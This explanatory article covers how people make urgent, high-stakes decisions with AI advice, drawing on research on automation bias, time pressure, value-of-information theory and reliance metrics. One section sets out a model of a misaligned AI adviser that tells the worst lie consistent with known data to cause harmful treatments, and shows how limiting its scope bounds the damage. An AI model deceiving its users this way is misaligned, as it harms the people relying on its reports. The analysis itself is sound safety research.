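# How people make urgent, high-stakes decisions with advice from AI

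## What an AI-advised urgent decision involves

An AI-advised urgent decision is a choice that a person or small group must make before a deadline, with advice from an AI system, when a mistake would have serious consequences or be impossible to reverse. The system, called an AI adviser, may recommend an action, rank the options or summarise the evidence, but the person or group makes the final choice. In many organisations, the adviser is part of a decision-support system, which is software built into the organisation's work that presents assessments or options to decision-makers.

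Psychologists studied how people take advice long before much of it came from computers. In their standard experiment, a person makes a decision, receives advice and then decides again, which shows the researcher what the advice changed. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses the same design for advice from AI. The design doesn't require a deadline or an irreversible outcome, and adding those conditions makes the subject more important and harder to study.

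Two examples show the range of AI-advised urgent decisions. An air-defence officer on a ship sees an unidentified aircraft approaching, and the ship's decision-support system classifies it as hostile and recommends firing. The officer has perhaps three minutes to choose between firing, which would kill everyone on board if the aircraft is an airliner, and waiting, which may lead to the loss of the ship if it is an attacker. In the second example, a legislator must vote by evening on an emergency bill that would let the government restrict movement. An AI adviser has summarised the bill and recommends voting for it.

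The right answer to the officer's question usually becomes known soon, because flight records, wreckage or the aircraft's next manoeuvre show what the aircraft was. Researchers call such an answer the ground truth and can score decisions against it. The legislator's vote may never have a right answer, because nobody can observe what would have happened had it gone the other way, and people who agree on every fact may still weigh liberty against safety differently. Parts of the legislator's task do have right answers, such as whether the summary correctly reports when the emergency powers expire.

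### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for oneself, either by accepting its output or by missing what it fails to flag. Early research on it dealt largely with aircraft. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions, and "disuse" for neglect of it, which they traced largely to false alarms. They argued that designers make false alarms more likely when they ignore how rare the danger is.

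When real threats are rare, even an accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms. Suppose that one aircraft in a thousand is hostile, and that a system flags 99 per cent of hostile aircraft and 5 per cent of harmless ones. Among a thousand aircraft, it will give about 51 warnings, of which 50 are false. An officer who has seen those 50 false alarms has a reason to ignore the next warning, though doing so is dangerous. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives real examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefits.

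In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested overreliance directly and distinguished two errors: missing an event that the machine did not announce (omission), and doing what the machine recommends even though other, valid information contradicts it (commission). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and reported their position on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned this group that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

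Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). The aided group also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65 per cent), even though the instructions contradicted gauges they knew to be right. Professionals made similar errors. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots in a related simulation shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they answered on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

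The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events against 83.68 for the unaided group. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the other twelve. The aid is therefore beneficial if every event matters equally, but it may do far more harm than good if one of the twelve is an airliner that the officer must not shoot down. A measure of decision loss, the shortfall in expected outcome against a stated benchmark, therefore has to weight each error by the seriousness of its consequences.

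The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it announced events correctly 81 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent, so their errors can't be explained simply by too high an opinion of it. Those who made more errors were more likely to say that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task. In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and having a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error. Telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions did not help, nor did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen. Training that explained the two errors cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change errors of omission. This result fits the warning in Alberdi (2009) that "over-reliance" covers several different mechanisms, and that training, the usual remedy, does not address all of them.

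Researchers have since extended the idea of automation bias from cockpit aids to AI, and Conti and Romeo (2025) reviewed the evidence. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several forms of AI advice. Participants overrode incorrect advice in 40.0 per cent of trials when it had no explanation and in 37.7 per cent when it had one, a difference well within chance. The students in Skitka's first experiment resisted about 35 per cent of wrong instructions. The tasks are too different for the two figures to show a trend, but in both experiments people failed to reject wrong advice more than half the time.

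### Aversion, reliance and trust

People also reject or discount machine advice that is good enough to follow, a tendency called algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) demonstrated it in five studies. In the first, participants played a university admissions officer and forecast how well business students had performed. Some saw a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned how accurate each was; others saw their own results, both sets of results, or neither. All then chose whether the model's estimates or their own would determine their pay for ten further forecasts. Participants who had watched the model make its forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. *Algorithm Aversion* concludes that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake. Since participants chose once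 for all ten forecasts, the result is stronger evidence about whether people will adopt an adviser than about how they treat a single recommendation with minutes left.

Four years later, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seemed to contradict the earlier finding. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a later meta-analysis of 163 studies that tried to reconcile the two results. The meta-analysis's framework predicts that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise resist it. The officer might therefore welcome an AI's reading of a radar track, while the legislator might resist its view of civil liberties. This is a guess from the framework, though, since neither task resembles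 most of the tasks in the experiments.

Overreliance is following a piece of advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. These terms describe what people do, whereas trust is an attitude towards the adviser. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) identifies 22 experimental papers that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and concludes that researchers still define and measure it in different ways. Twenty of the 22 studied novices, so their findings may not apply to naval officers or members of a parliament.

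The definition is also difficult to apply. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) hold that to complement the machine, people must follow a recommendation if and only if it is correct. People cannot meet that standard when they cannot tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if an adviser's errors are random and undetectable, and it is more accurate than the human on average, the best policy is to follow it every time. An officer who adopts that policy and fires on the wrong aircraft has overrelied by definition, yet may have made the best choice the information allowed. The legislator's case is harder still because, without ground truth, nobody can apply the labels to the vote.

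### What time pressure does without an adviser

People are under time pressure when they have less time to decide than they would otherwise take. Five hours can be severe pressure when the decision is about a bill of several hundred pages. Experiments usually give people only seconds to choose, with modest sums at stake, which matters when interpreting their results.

Findings about attention are more dependable. *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation* (Lin and Jia, 2023) reviews earlier work in which severe time pressure narrowed perception, reduced the use of available clues and left people less able to weigh several explanations or adapt to a new situation. Under moderate time limits, people sometimes worked the same way but faster. An earlier review in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions* (Wegier and Spaniol, 2015) adds that people under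 pressure may rely more on what they already know and less on information from others, and may give bad news more weight. The implications for AI advice are unclear. A hurried person might accept a recommendation because it saves searching, or dismiss it because it comes from an outside source.

The evidence is much less settled on whether time pressure makes people take more risks. In *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2024) brought together four decades of research, in which 38.5 per cent of the effects showed more risk-taking under time pressure and 61.5 per cent showed less. They proposed that the effect depends on the kind of time limit, how noticeable and severe the bad outcomes are, and how vulnerable the person is to them.

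The effect of time pressure on risk-taking varies between experiments. Lin and Jia had 38 students choose repeatedly between a small and a large stake, with equal chances of winning and losing. The students picked the large stake more often when they had one second than when they had two or three. Wegier and Spaniol offered 40 students a sure amount or a gamble. When losses were at stake, the students gambled less under time pressure (32 per cent of choices against 38 per cent). For gains they gambled slightly more, but the difference could be chance. In a second experiment, participants learned the odds by sampling outcomes, and the deadline had no effect on risk-taking. In the *Tempus Fugit* experiments, time pressure made people more cautious about losses but did not change their risk-taking for gains. Yet in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, an eye-tracking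 study from 2026, hurried participants took more risk when the options were presented as losses and less when they were presented as gains. They also looked at less of the information on the screen.

Part of the apparent boldness may be noise. *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, by Olschewski and Rieskamp, found more risky choices under time pressure, but its modelling attributed the increase to less consistent choices and found no systematic change in people's liking for risk. If haste makes choices more random, someone who normally takes a gamble three times in ten will take it closer to five times in ten, even though they like risk no more than before. If this is right, a hurried officer is more erratic than reckless, and a consistent adviser could help.

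### Three ways an advised decision can fail

The adviser can be wrong. The ship's system can label an airliner as hostile, or the summary of the emergency bill can wrongly show the powers lapsing after 30 days when the text lets a minister renew them. Whether harm follows depends on whether the person has other information and enough time to look at it. The students in Skitka's experiment had accurate gauges and still followed most of the wrong instructions, so having a person check the advice is weak protection on its own.

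Good advice can also fail to help because the person weighs it badly. The officer who has heard 50 false warnings dismisses the true one, or the legislator distrusts machines and ignores an accurate note about the renewal clause. When the advice is a number, such as the probability that an aircraft is hostile, a person can give it slightly or far too much or too little weight. Researchers then measure the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them. Making the adviser more accurate does not fix this problem and may make it more harmful, because the person loses more by ignoring better advice.

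The remaining danger is that advice narrows the options a person considers. If the system ranks three sound ways of engaging the aircraft, the officer may pick the best one without thinking of making another radio call. The legislator may read a fair summary of the case for and against the bill and never ask whether a version limited to two weeks could pass. In both cases, the advice may be accurate and the person may weigh it sensibly, but the decision can still suffer because nobody examined another option. An experiment that scores only whether people accept or reject a recommendation will miss this problem.

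Errors of omission are the nearest laboratory equivalent, because when the aid reported nothing, people relied on that instead of checking for themselves. Agreeing with an AI may have a similar effect. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less. A legislator who is already inclined to vote yes and is advised to do so has little prompting to read further and, with a deadline, has a reason to stop.

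### The kinds of evidence

Researchers can use formal models to establish the conditions under which advice makes a decision worse, but not how often those conditions hold. Laboratory experiments can measure that frequency, within limits. Experimenters control the advice, the deadline and the ground truth, so they can distinguish bad advice from bad weighing of advice, but their participants are usually novices who lose little by being wrong. Studies of soldiers and officers involve trained professionals facing simulated threats. Wargames are better suited to studying the narrowing of options because a group can argue and invent its own, although a game seldom has a known correct answer.

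Votes and public administration records show what real officials decided, but an analyst can rarely observe what the same official would have decided unaided. Case reports cover decisions with real deadlines and stakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), for instance, examines incidents in Army and Navy air defence. Investigators write such reports because something went wrong, so the reports can show how a failure unfolded but not how often such failures happen. Experiments on urgent governance decisions are scarce, so there is far more direct evidence on the officer's problem than on the legislator's.

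## Theory: when advice makes a decision worse

Decision theorists have proved that free information never makes a rational person worse off on average. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version of the proof in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Advice can therefore make a rational person worse off on average only if at least one of the proof's assumptions fails.

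Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the proof with a horse race. A bettor can stay out or back one of two horses, winning $1 if the horse wins and losing $2 if it doesn't. Without a forecast, each horse has an even chance, so either bet loses 50 cents on average and the bettor should stay out. But horse A has a three-in-four chance in rain, and horse B has the same chance in sunshine. A bettor who hears an accurate weather forecast can therefore back the favourite and make 25 cents on average. The bettor could ignore a useless forecast and stay out.

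In general:

Σₑ p(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ EU(a)

e is something the person might learn, p(e) is its probability, and EU(a) is the expected utility of action a. The person chooses an action after learning e on the left side, and before learning it on the right. After learning e, they can still take the action they would have chosen beforehand, so the left side can't be smaller.

### Assumptions that fail under a deadline

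Good assumed that getting the information uses no resources. Under a deadline it uses time, and an officer who spends one of three minutes reading the system's report can't spend that minute on a radio call. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms adds that the same actions must still be available afterwards and that looking must not change the situation. His counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. In an emergency, an option may also expire while the person is reading about it.

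The person must also be certain that they will revise their beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. Neth argues that nobody should be certain of this, and shows that someone who doubts it can have good reason to refuse free information. An officer who expects a flashing "hostile" label to sway them too much might reasonably study the radar track before looking at the label.

Unlike the bettor, who knew how much the weather mattered, the user of a new AI adviser may know only that it is right somewhere between 60 and 95 per cent of the time. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for imprecise beliefs like this. According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), the guarantee holds again if people can ignore the information, but a cautious person who has to act on it can end up worse off. An officer may not feel free to ignore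 a warning if they would have to explain that choice to a superior.

Information can also harm the person who receives it because of how other people react. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of games in which moving first is an advantage and the second player does worse by seeing the first player's move. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) proves that someone who investigates before hearing from an informed sender can do worse than someone who doesn't.

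These cases are exceptions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists several of them but concludes that, under a broad range of conditions, rational people should expect to do at least as well by getting information before they act as by acting without it.

### Advice that stops a check

In Good's setting, the person receives information and then acts. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) adds a stage between the two. The AI's advice shifts the person's initial belief about the situation. The person then decides how much more to find out, weighing the benefit of a better decision against the effort of checking, and acts on everything they have learned. Economists call this a rational-inattention model because the person ignores information only when it isn't worth the effort.

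Chen and colleagues distinguish decision quality, the expected payoff of the final action, from net value, which is decision quality minus the effort of checking. The person maximises net value. If advice makes checking seem unnecessary, the person may skip it, saving more effort than the check was worth to them but making a worse decision.

An example with made-up numbers shows how. The legislator from the previous section would support the emergency bill if its powers expire after 30 days and oppose it if a minister can renew them. Before reading anything, they think the two possibilities are equally likely. A wrong vote does 100 units of harm. Finding the clause and tracing the older laws it amends takes effort equivalent to 15 units of harm and always reveals the truth. The AI's summary describes the powers as either expiring or renewable, and the legislator knows how often such summaries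 are right.

| Adviser | Expected loss from voting without reading | Does the legislator read the clause? | Wrong votes per 1,000 | Average cost per vote, including reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | Yes | 0 | 15 |
| 80% accurate | 20 | Yes | 0 | 15 |
| 90% accurate | 10 | No | 100 | 10 |
| 99% accurate | 1 | No | 10 | 1 |

The 90 per cent adviser leads to more wrong votes than the 80 per cent adviser, because the legislator trusts it enough to stop reading. That choice is still sensible for the legislator, since a 10 per cent risk of losing 100 is an expected loss of 10, which is less than the 15 units of work that reading takes. But the public suffers 100 wrong votes, and gains nothing in return if the saving only spares the legislator effort. It may come out ahead if the legislator uses the time to catch an error in another emergency bill.

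A deadline makes checking more burdensome. In this example, an adviser with accuracy *a* lowers decision quality when the burden of checking is more than (1 − *a*) × 100 but less than 50. If the burden rises from 15 to 25, a legislator with the 80 per cent adviser also stops checking and casts 200 wrong votes per thousand. If it rises to 60, the legislator wouldn't read the clause even without advice. They would guess and be wrong half the time, so any adviser who is right more than half the time helps. Advice is therefore most dangerous when people have enough time that they would check without it, but so little that they don't bother once they have it.

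### Why the number of possibilities matters

The illustration depends on the check taking a fixed amount of effort. Chen and colleagues instead assume that the effort depends on how much uncertainty the check is expected to remove, often measured by Shannon entropy, and that people can check partially. They prove that, under these assumptions, advice never lowers decision quality when there are only two possible states of the world. Suppose a person would keep checking until they were 95 per cent sure of one state or the other. If advice makes them 90 per cent sure, they still check until they reach 95 per cent for either state. If it makes them 97 per cent sure, they stop, but they are already surer than the check would have made them. The result doesn't apply to reading one decisive clause, because that is closer to an all-or-nothing check.

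With three possible states, advice can lower decision quality even under their assumption. In their example, a clinician decides whether to treat a patient who may have a severe condition (10 per cent chance), be at low risk (30 per cent) or have a condition that makes treatment harmful (60 per cent). Treatment is worth 3, 1 and −3 in these cases, and withholding it is worth 0. Without AI, the clinician runs some tests and treats about 86 per cent of severe patients, 44 per cent of low-risk patients and 1 per cent of those whom treatment would harm. Decision quality is 0.364, and subtracting the cost of testing leaves a net value of 0.120.

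Now suppose an AI identifies every severe case without error. The clinician treats those patients immediately. For the rest, treatment has a two in three chance of doing harm, and testing to find those who would benefit is no longer worthwhile, so the clinician treats none of them. Decision quality falls by 17.6 per cent to 0.300, while net value rises to 0.300 because the clinician does no tests. The advice adds about 0.069 to decision quality by catching the remaining severe cases and preventing a few harmful treatments, but low-risk patients lose benefits worth 0.133. Evaluating only the AI's accuracy would not reveal the drop in decision quality.

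Advice can also draw attention away from what matters most. In another of their examples, a person sorts cases into three serious categories, each worth 30 when correctly identified, and a routine category worth 5. Without advice, the person concentrates on the serious categories and never uses the routine label. The AI makes a routine case seem more likely four times in five, and the person then labels about 85 per cent of those cases routine. In the model, this lowers decision quality by only 0.6 per cent.

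In general, whether advice can lower decision quality depends on whether a function G is convex. G(μ) is the decision quality that a person reaches after starting with belief μ and doing whatever checking seems worthwhile. Advice moves the person from their starting belief to one of several possible beliefs, whose average is the starting belief. If G is convex, its average across those beliefs is at least as high as its value at the starting belief, so no advice can lower decision quality on average. Chen and colleagues prove that if G isn't convex, an adviser with only two possible messages can lower it for some starting belief.

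They also prove that whenever harmful advice exists, some way of making advice steadily more informative first lowers decision quality and then raises it. In one example, quality is 5.36 without AI, 4.42 with a crude adviser that can send only two different messages, and 5.72 when the AI reveals the full truth. Making advice easier to interpret can also lower decision quality, because people who understand it with less effort may also check less.

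### An adviser that may be working against its user

All these advisers can be uninformative or wrong, but none is trying to cause harm. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies an AI that either shares its user's aims (aligned) or wants the opposite (misaligned). The user can't tell which it is. The user decides what information about patients to give the AI, which then reports how that information relates to the need for a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs the treatment earns the user 1, treating one who doesn't loses 1, and leaving a patient untreated earns 0. The user therefore treats every group in which, according to the AI's report, at least half the patients need treatment.

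Fudenberg and Liang show how a misaligned AI could mislead a designer who rejects any claim that conflicts with established data. Suppose the designer knows that 40 per cent of patients need treatment and lets the AI see a trait that exactly those patients have. An aligned AI reports this, and the designer earns an average of 0.4 per patient. A misaligned AI reports that nobody with the trait needs treatment and that two-thirds of the others do. Two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the lie fits the data. The designer treats the 60 per cent without the trait, none of whom need it, and loses an average of 0.6 per patient.

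The safeguard works better when few people need treatment. If 25 per cent of patients need it, the AI can't claim that half of a group needs treatment when the group contains more than half of all patients. If the AI can only distinguish 1 per cent of patients from the other 99 per cent, it can cause the wrong treatment of at most that 1 per cent. The designer can therefore limit the damage by limiting the share of cases the AI can influence, but this also limits how much an aligned AI can help.

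When fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, the possible loss equals the possible gain, however much scope the AI has. A designer who weighs the best and worst cases by the chance that the AI is aligned or misaligned should therefore give it full scope if it is more likely aligned than not, and otherwise none. When 40 per cent need treatment, limited scope is sometimes the best choice. Letting the AI influence just under a fifth of patients risks a loss of about 0.2 for a possible gain of 0.2, while full scope risks a loss of 0.6 for a possible gain of 0.4. The designer should then give the AI full scope if the chance of misalignment is below one in three, limited scope if it is between one in three and one in two, and none if it is higher.

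These bounds on the damage rest on extreme assumptions. The misaligned AI knows the truth and chooses the worst lie that fits the data, and the true relationship between traits and treatment is as unfavourable as possible. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and repeated dealings with the AI to future work. Their model also has no deadline, but it implies that people should set limits on an AI's influence before an emergency begins.

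The safeguard also needs a reliable record of similar cases. Suppose one aircraft in a thousand is hostile, and a navy fires only when an aircraft is at least as likely to be hostile as not. An account consistent with that rate can make at most two aircraft in a thousand look like targets, though either could be an airliner. The legislator has no comparable record of emergency bills to check the AI's claims against.

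### Options that never reach the decision-maker

Good's proof also assumes that advice leaves the person's options intact. In the opinion piece *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that military AI can remove options without anyone noticing. In Talbert's scenario, an AI searches imagery and highlights one building as the best target, having already filtered out other targets and other explanations of the evidence. The commander can approve or reject the strike, but can't compare it with the alternatives because the AI never showed them.

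Talbert distinguishes this problem from automation bias, which the article describes as giving too much weight to one of several visible options. Errors of omission are closer, but the students in Skitka's study could have found the unannounced events by checking their gauges. Talbert's commander has no display of the rejected targets, and warning the commander not to trust the AI too much wouldn't reveal what was missing.

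Staff officers and civil servants often leave options out too, because nobody can consider everything before a deadline, and Talbert concedes that the failure "is not new". Leaving options out can even help, and the case against AI triage depends on what the AI replaces. Suppose there are ten possible responses to a crisis and time to examine three. A person who picks three at random has a 30 per cent chance of including the best one. An AI shortlist that includes it 80 per cent of the time is much better than that, but worse than a staff shortlist that includes it 90 per cent of the time.

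An AI's omissions could be harder to correct than a staff officer's. A commander can ask a staff officer which options they rejected and why, but an AI system can show its rejected options only if its designers built in a way to do so. Many units may also use the same system and miss the same option, which gives an adversary a reason to study its blind spots. Talbert describes a training exercise in which a surveillance AI gave low priority to footage of a man who had lowered his head and put on a simple disguise. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised his walk. This is one anecdote, but it shows how a person can recover something an AI has filtered out, if the original material is still available and there is time to look.

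Talbert's main remedy is to require systems to present competing explanations, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty when a decision deserves more thought. The commander would need time to read these, and Talbert accepts that some safeguards may be impractical when a defence has only seconds to respond.

### What experiments could test

Chen and colleagues assume that people know how reliable the advice is and how burdensome it is to check, and that they respond correctly to both. Skitka's students did not meet this assumption, because they underestimated how reliable their aid was. The model could still predict behaviour reasonably well if people check less when checking is more burdensome.

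Researchers could test this by giving people advisers of different accuracy and recording both what they check and what they decide, though recording checks is harder outside a laboratory. In a task like the legislator's, final decisions should get worse when the adviser becomes just accurate enough that people stop checking, then improve as it becomes more accurate still. People should start checking again if mistakes carry a larger penalty or checks become easier. If they don't, habit or misplaced trust is a better explanation than a sensible saving of effort. Varying the time limit would test whether advice does the most harm under moderate time pressure.

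Fudenberg and Liang's bounds are mathematical results, so an experiment can't refute them, but it could test whether people take the precautions that follow from the model. Researchers could give participants a false report that matches every total they know, and tell them the chance that the adviser is hostile. They could then see whether participants limit the number of cases the adviser can influence, or treat the match as proof that the adviser is honest.

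An experiment to test the argument about omitted options would have to let people propose their own. Some participants would receive a shortlist from an AI, some would receive one from human staff, and some would receive none. The researcher would leave the best option off both lists and count how many people in each group suggested it. If both lists made people equally less likely to suggest it than having no list, the problem would be shortlisting under a deadline, regardless of who makes the list.

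## Measures of loss when the right answer is known

Researchers who run such experiments have to choose a measure for scoring decisions, even when the right answer is known. The same decisions can look better on one measure and worse on another.

### How far people follow advice

When the advice is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

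Suppose an officer puts the chance that an aircraft is hostile at 40 per cent, sees that the system puts it at 80 per cent, and settles on 50 per cent. The officer moved 10 of a possible 40 points, so the weight given to the advice is 0.25. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. It is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate. Averages can also mislead, because a group average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice, or that half the group ignored it and half adopted it.

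The weight of advice doesn't show whether the officer moved far enough. If the officer's errors and the system's are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight depends on how large their errors usually are. If the system's typical error is half the officer's, the best weight is 0.8, which would take the officer to 72 per cent. An officer who would fire only above 90 per cent would hold fire at either 50 or 72 per cent, so underweighting the advice does no damage in this case.

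For a choice between two actions, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives a formula for the switch rate:

switch rate = decisions changed to match the adviser ÷ decisions on which the person first disagreed with the adviser

This is more informative than counting how often final decisions match the advice, since many of those matches would have happened anyway. But the switch rate ignores whether the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues therefore divide the disagreements into two groups and calculate a rate for each:

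relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the adviser right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right and the adviser wrong

A perfect decision-maker scores 1 on both rates. Researchers have to read the two together, as an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was wrong half the time by design. Those who received no explanations refused wrong advice in 72 per cent of the relevant cases and right advice in 70 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues take the first figure as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice, but most of that apparent good judgement was a reluctance to change their minds, since participants refused right advice almost as often.

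*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong scores 1, and the participants without explanations score about 1.05. The ratio doesn't show how often people follow advice. Someone who follows 2 per cent of right advice and 1 per cent of wrong advice scores 2, and so does someone who follows 90 per cent of right advice and 45 per cent of wrong advice.

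A single pooled score can rise without people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. If an adviser is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that people got better at distinguishing them. A pooled score can also hide a trade-off that the paired rates show. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance compared with explanations that highlighted features, but reduced relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

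Researchers sometimes use different labels for the same outcome, so readers comparing studies need to check what each label means. When someone with a wrong answer switches to correct AI advice, some researchers call it "correct AI reliance" and others "beneficial over-reliance", according to the review by Raees and Papangelis.

### When advice lowers accuracy

The paired rates don't show whether advice helps overall, because that also depends on how often the person and the adviser are right. Let *h* be the person's accuracy alone and *a* the adviser's accuracy. When the two disagree, let *c* be the share of right advice the person follows and *w* the share of wrong advice the person follows. In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, *c* is relative AI reliance and *w* is 1 minus relative self-reliance.

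Assume that there are two options, that the person's errors are independent of the adviser's, and that the person never changes a decision the adviser agrees with. The final decision can then be right in three ways. Both may have been right from the start, which happens with probability *ah*. The person may have been wrong and followed right advice, or been right and refused wrong advice. Adding these gives:

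advised accuracy = *ah* + *a*(1 − *h*)*c* + (1 − *a*)*h*(1 − *w*)

The table applies the formula to 1,000 decisions by someone who is right 70 per cent of the time without advice, and who follows 80 per cent of right advice and 70 per cent of wrong advice.

| First decision and advice | Cases with a 90% accurate adviser | Final decision right | Cases with a 50% accurate adviser | Final decision right |
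|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 630 | 350 | 350 |
| Person wrong, adviser right | 270 | 216 | 150 | 120 |
| Person right, adviser wrong | 70 | 21 | 350 | 105 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 867 | 1,000 | 575 |

The better adviser raises accuracy from 0.7 to 0.867, while the worse one lowers it to 0.575. The person's paired rates are the same with both advisers, and the switch rate is nearly the same (78 per cent with the better adviser and 73 per cent with the worse). An adviser could be 90 per cent accurate in tests but 50 per cent accurate in an emergency unlike anything in its training data, and the user's behaviour would not reveal the change.

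Advice lowers accuracy when it spoils more right decisions than it repairs wrong ones:

(1 − *a*)*hw* > *a*(1 − *h*)*c*

For the person in the table, the gains from right advice equal the losses from wrong advice when the adviser is right about 67 per cent of the time. If the person followed right and wrong advice equally often, the adviser would have to be at least as accurate as the person to avoid doing harm. If they followed wrong advice only half as often as right advice, an adviser that was right 54 per cent of the time would be accurate enough.

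Skilled people get more answers right alone, so bad advice has more chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one. An adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time raises the accuracy of the person in the table from 70 to 79 per cent. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time alone, and follows advice at the same rates, drops to 84 per cent. An adviser that helps novices in an experiment may therefore harm experts, unless the experts are better at rejecting its mistakes.

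Schemmer and colleagues published enough figures to test the formula. Participants who received advice without explanations were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own. The formula predicts that advice would lower this to 54.3 per cent, and it fell to 53.9. For participants who also received explanations, the formula predicts a rise from 53.9 to 54.6 per cent, but accuracy rose to 56.3. The formula correctly predicts the direction of both changes, though the changes are small and it underestimates the second. Its assumptions may not have held exactly.

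Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because the officer and the system may both misread an aircraft when they rely on the same faulty radar track. If the person is wrong whenever the 90 per cent adviser is wrong, both are wrong in 100 cases per thousand instead of 30, and the person can never correct the adviser. Accuracy for the person in the table then falls only from 0.867 to 0.860, because they seldom corrected the adviser anyway. Someone who followed 90 per cent of right advice and 10 per cent of wrong advice would drop from 0.936 to 0.880. Shared errors therefore reduce accuracy most for people who are best at judging advice. The paired rates don't reflect this loss, because they leave out cases in which the person and the adviser agree.

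These calculations also require a first decision made without advice. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking for one changes the task, because people may cling to their first answer or have thought harder before the advice arrives. An officer with three minutes may not have time to make a first decision without advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for cases where people see the advice from the start. To work out how much right and wrong advice people followed in a choice between two options, the method requires only the AI's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that people followed, and the accuracy of the final decisions.

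In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right 70 per cent of the time and a person follows 70 per cent of its recommendations. Final accuracy could be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent, depending on which recommendations the person follows, and would average 58 per cent if they couldn't tell right advice from wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues also score the quality of reliance from 0 to 1 by where final accuracy falls in its possible range. This score is comparable only between people who follow the AI equally often. By their formula, a person who can't tell this AI's right advice from wrong scores 0.3 after following 70 per cent of it, but 0.7 after following 30 per cent.

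### Why accuracy is not loss

All these measures give every mistake the same weight. Suppose officers assess 100 radar contacts, first without advice and then with it.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks | 5 | 6 |
| Missed threats | 5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 93% |
| Loss, if a wrong attack costs 10 and a missed threat costs 1 | 55 | 61 |

The advice prevents four missed threats and causes one extra wrong attack. This improves accuracy but increases the loss, which is the sum of all errors, each weighted by its severity. The benchmark is a perfect set of decisions, which has a loss of zero.

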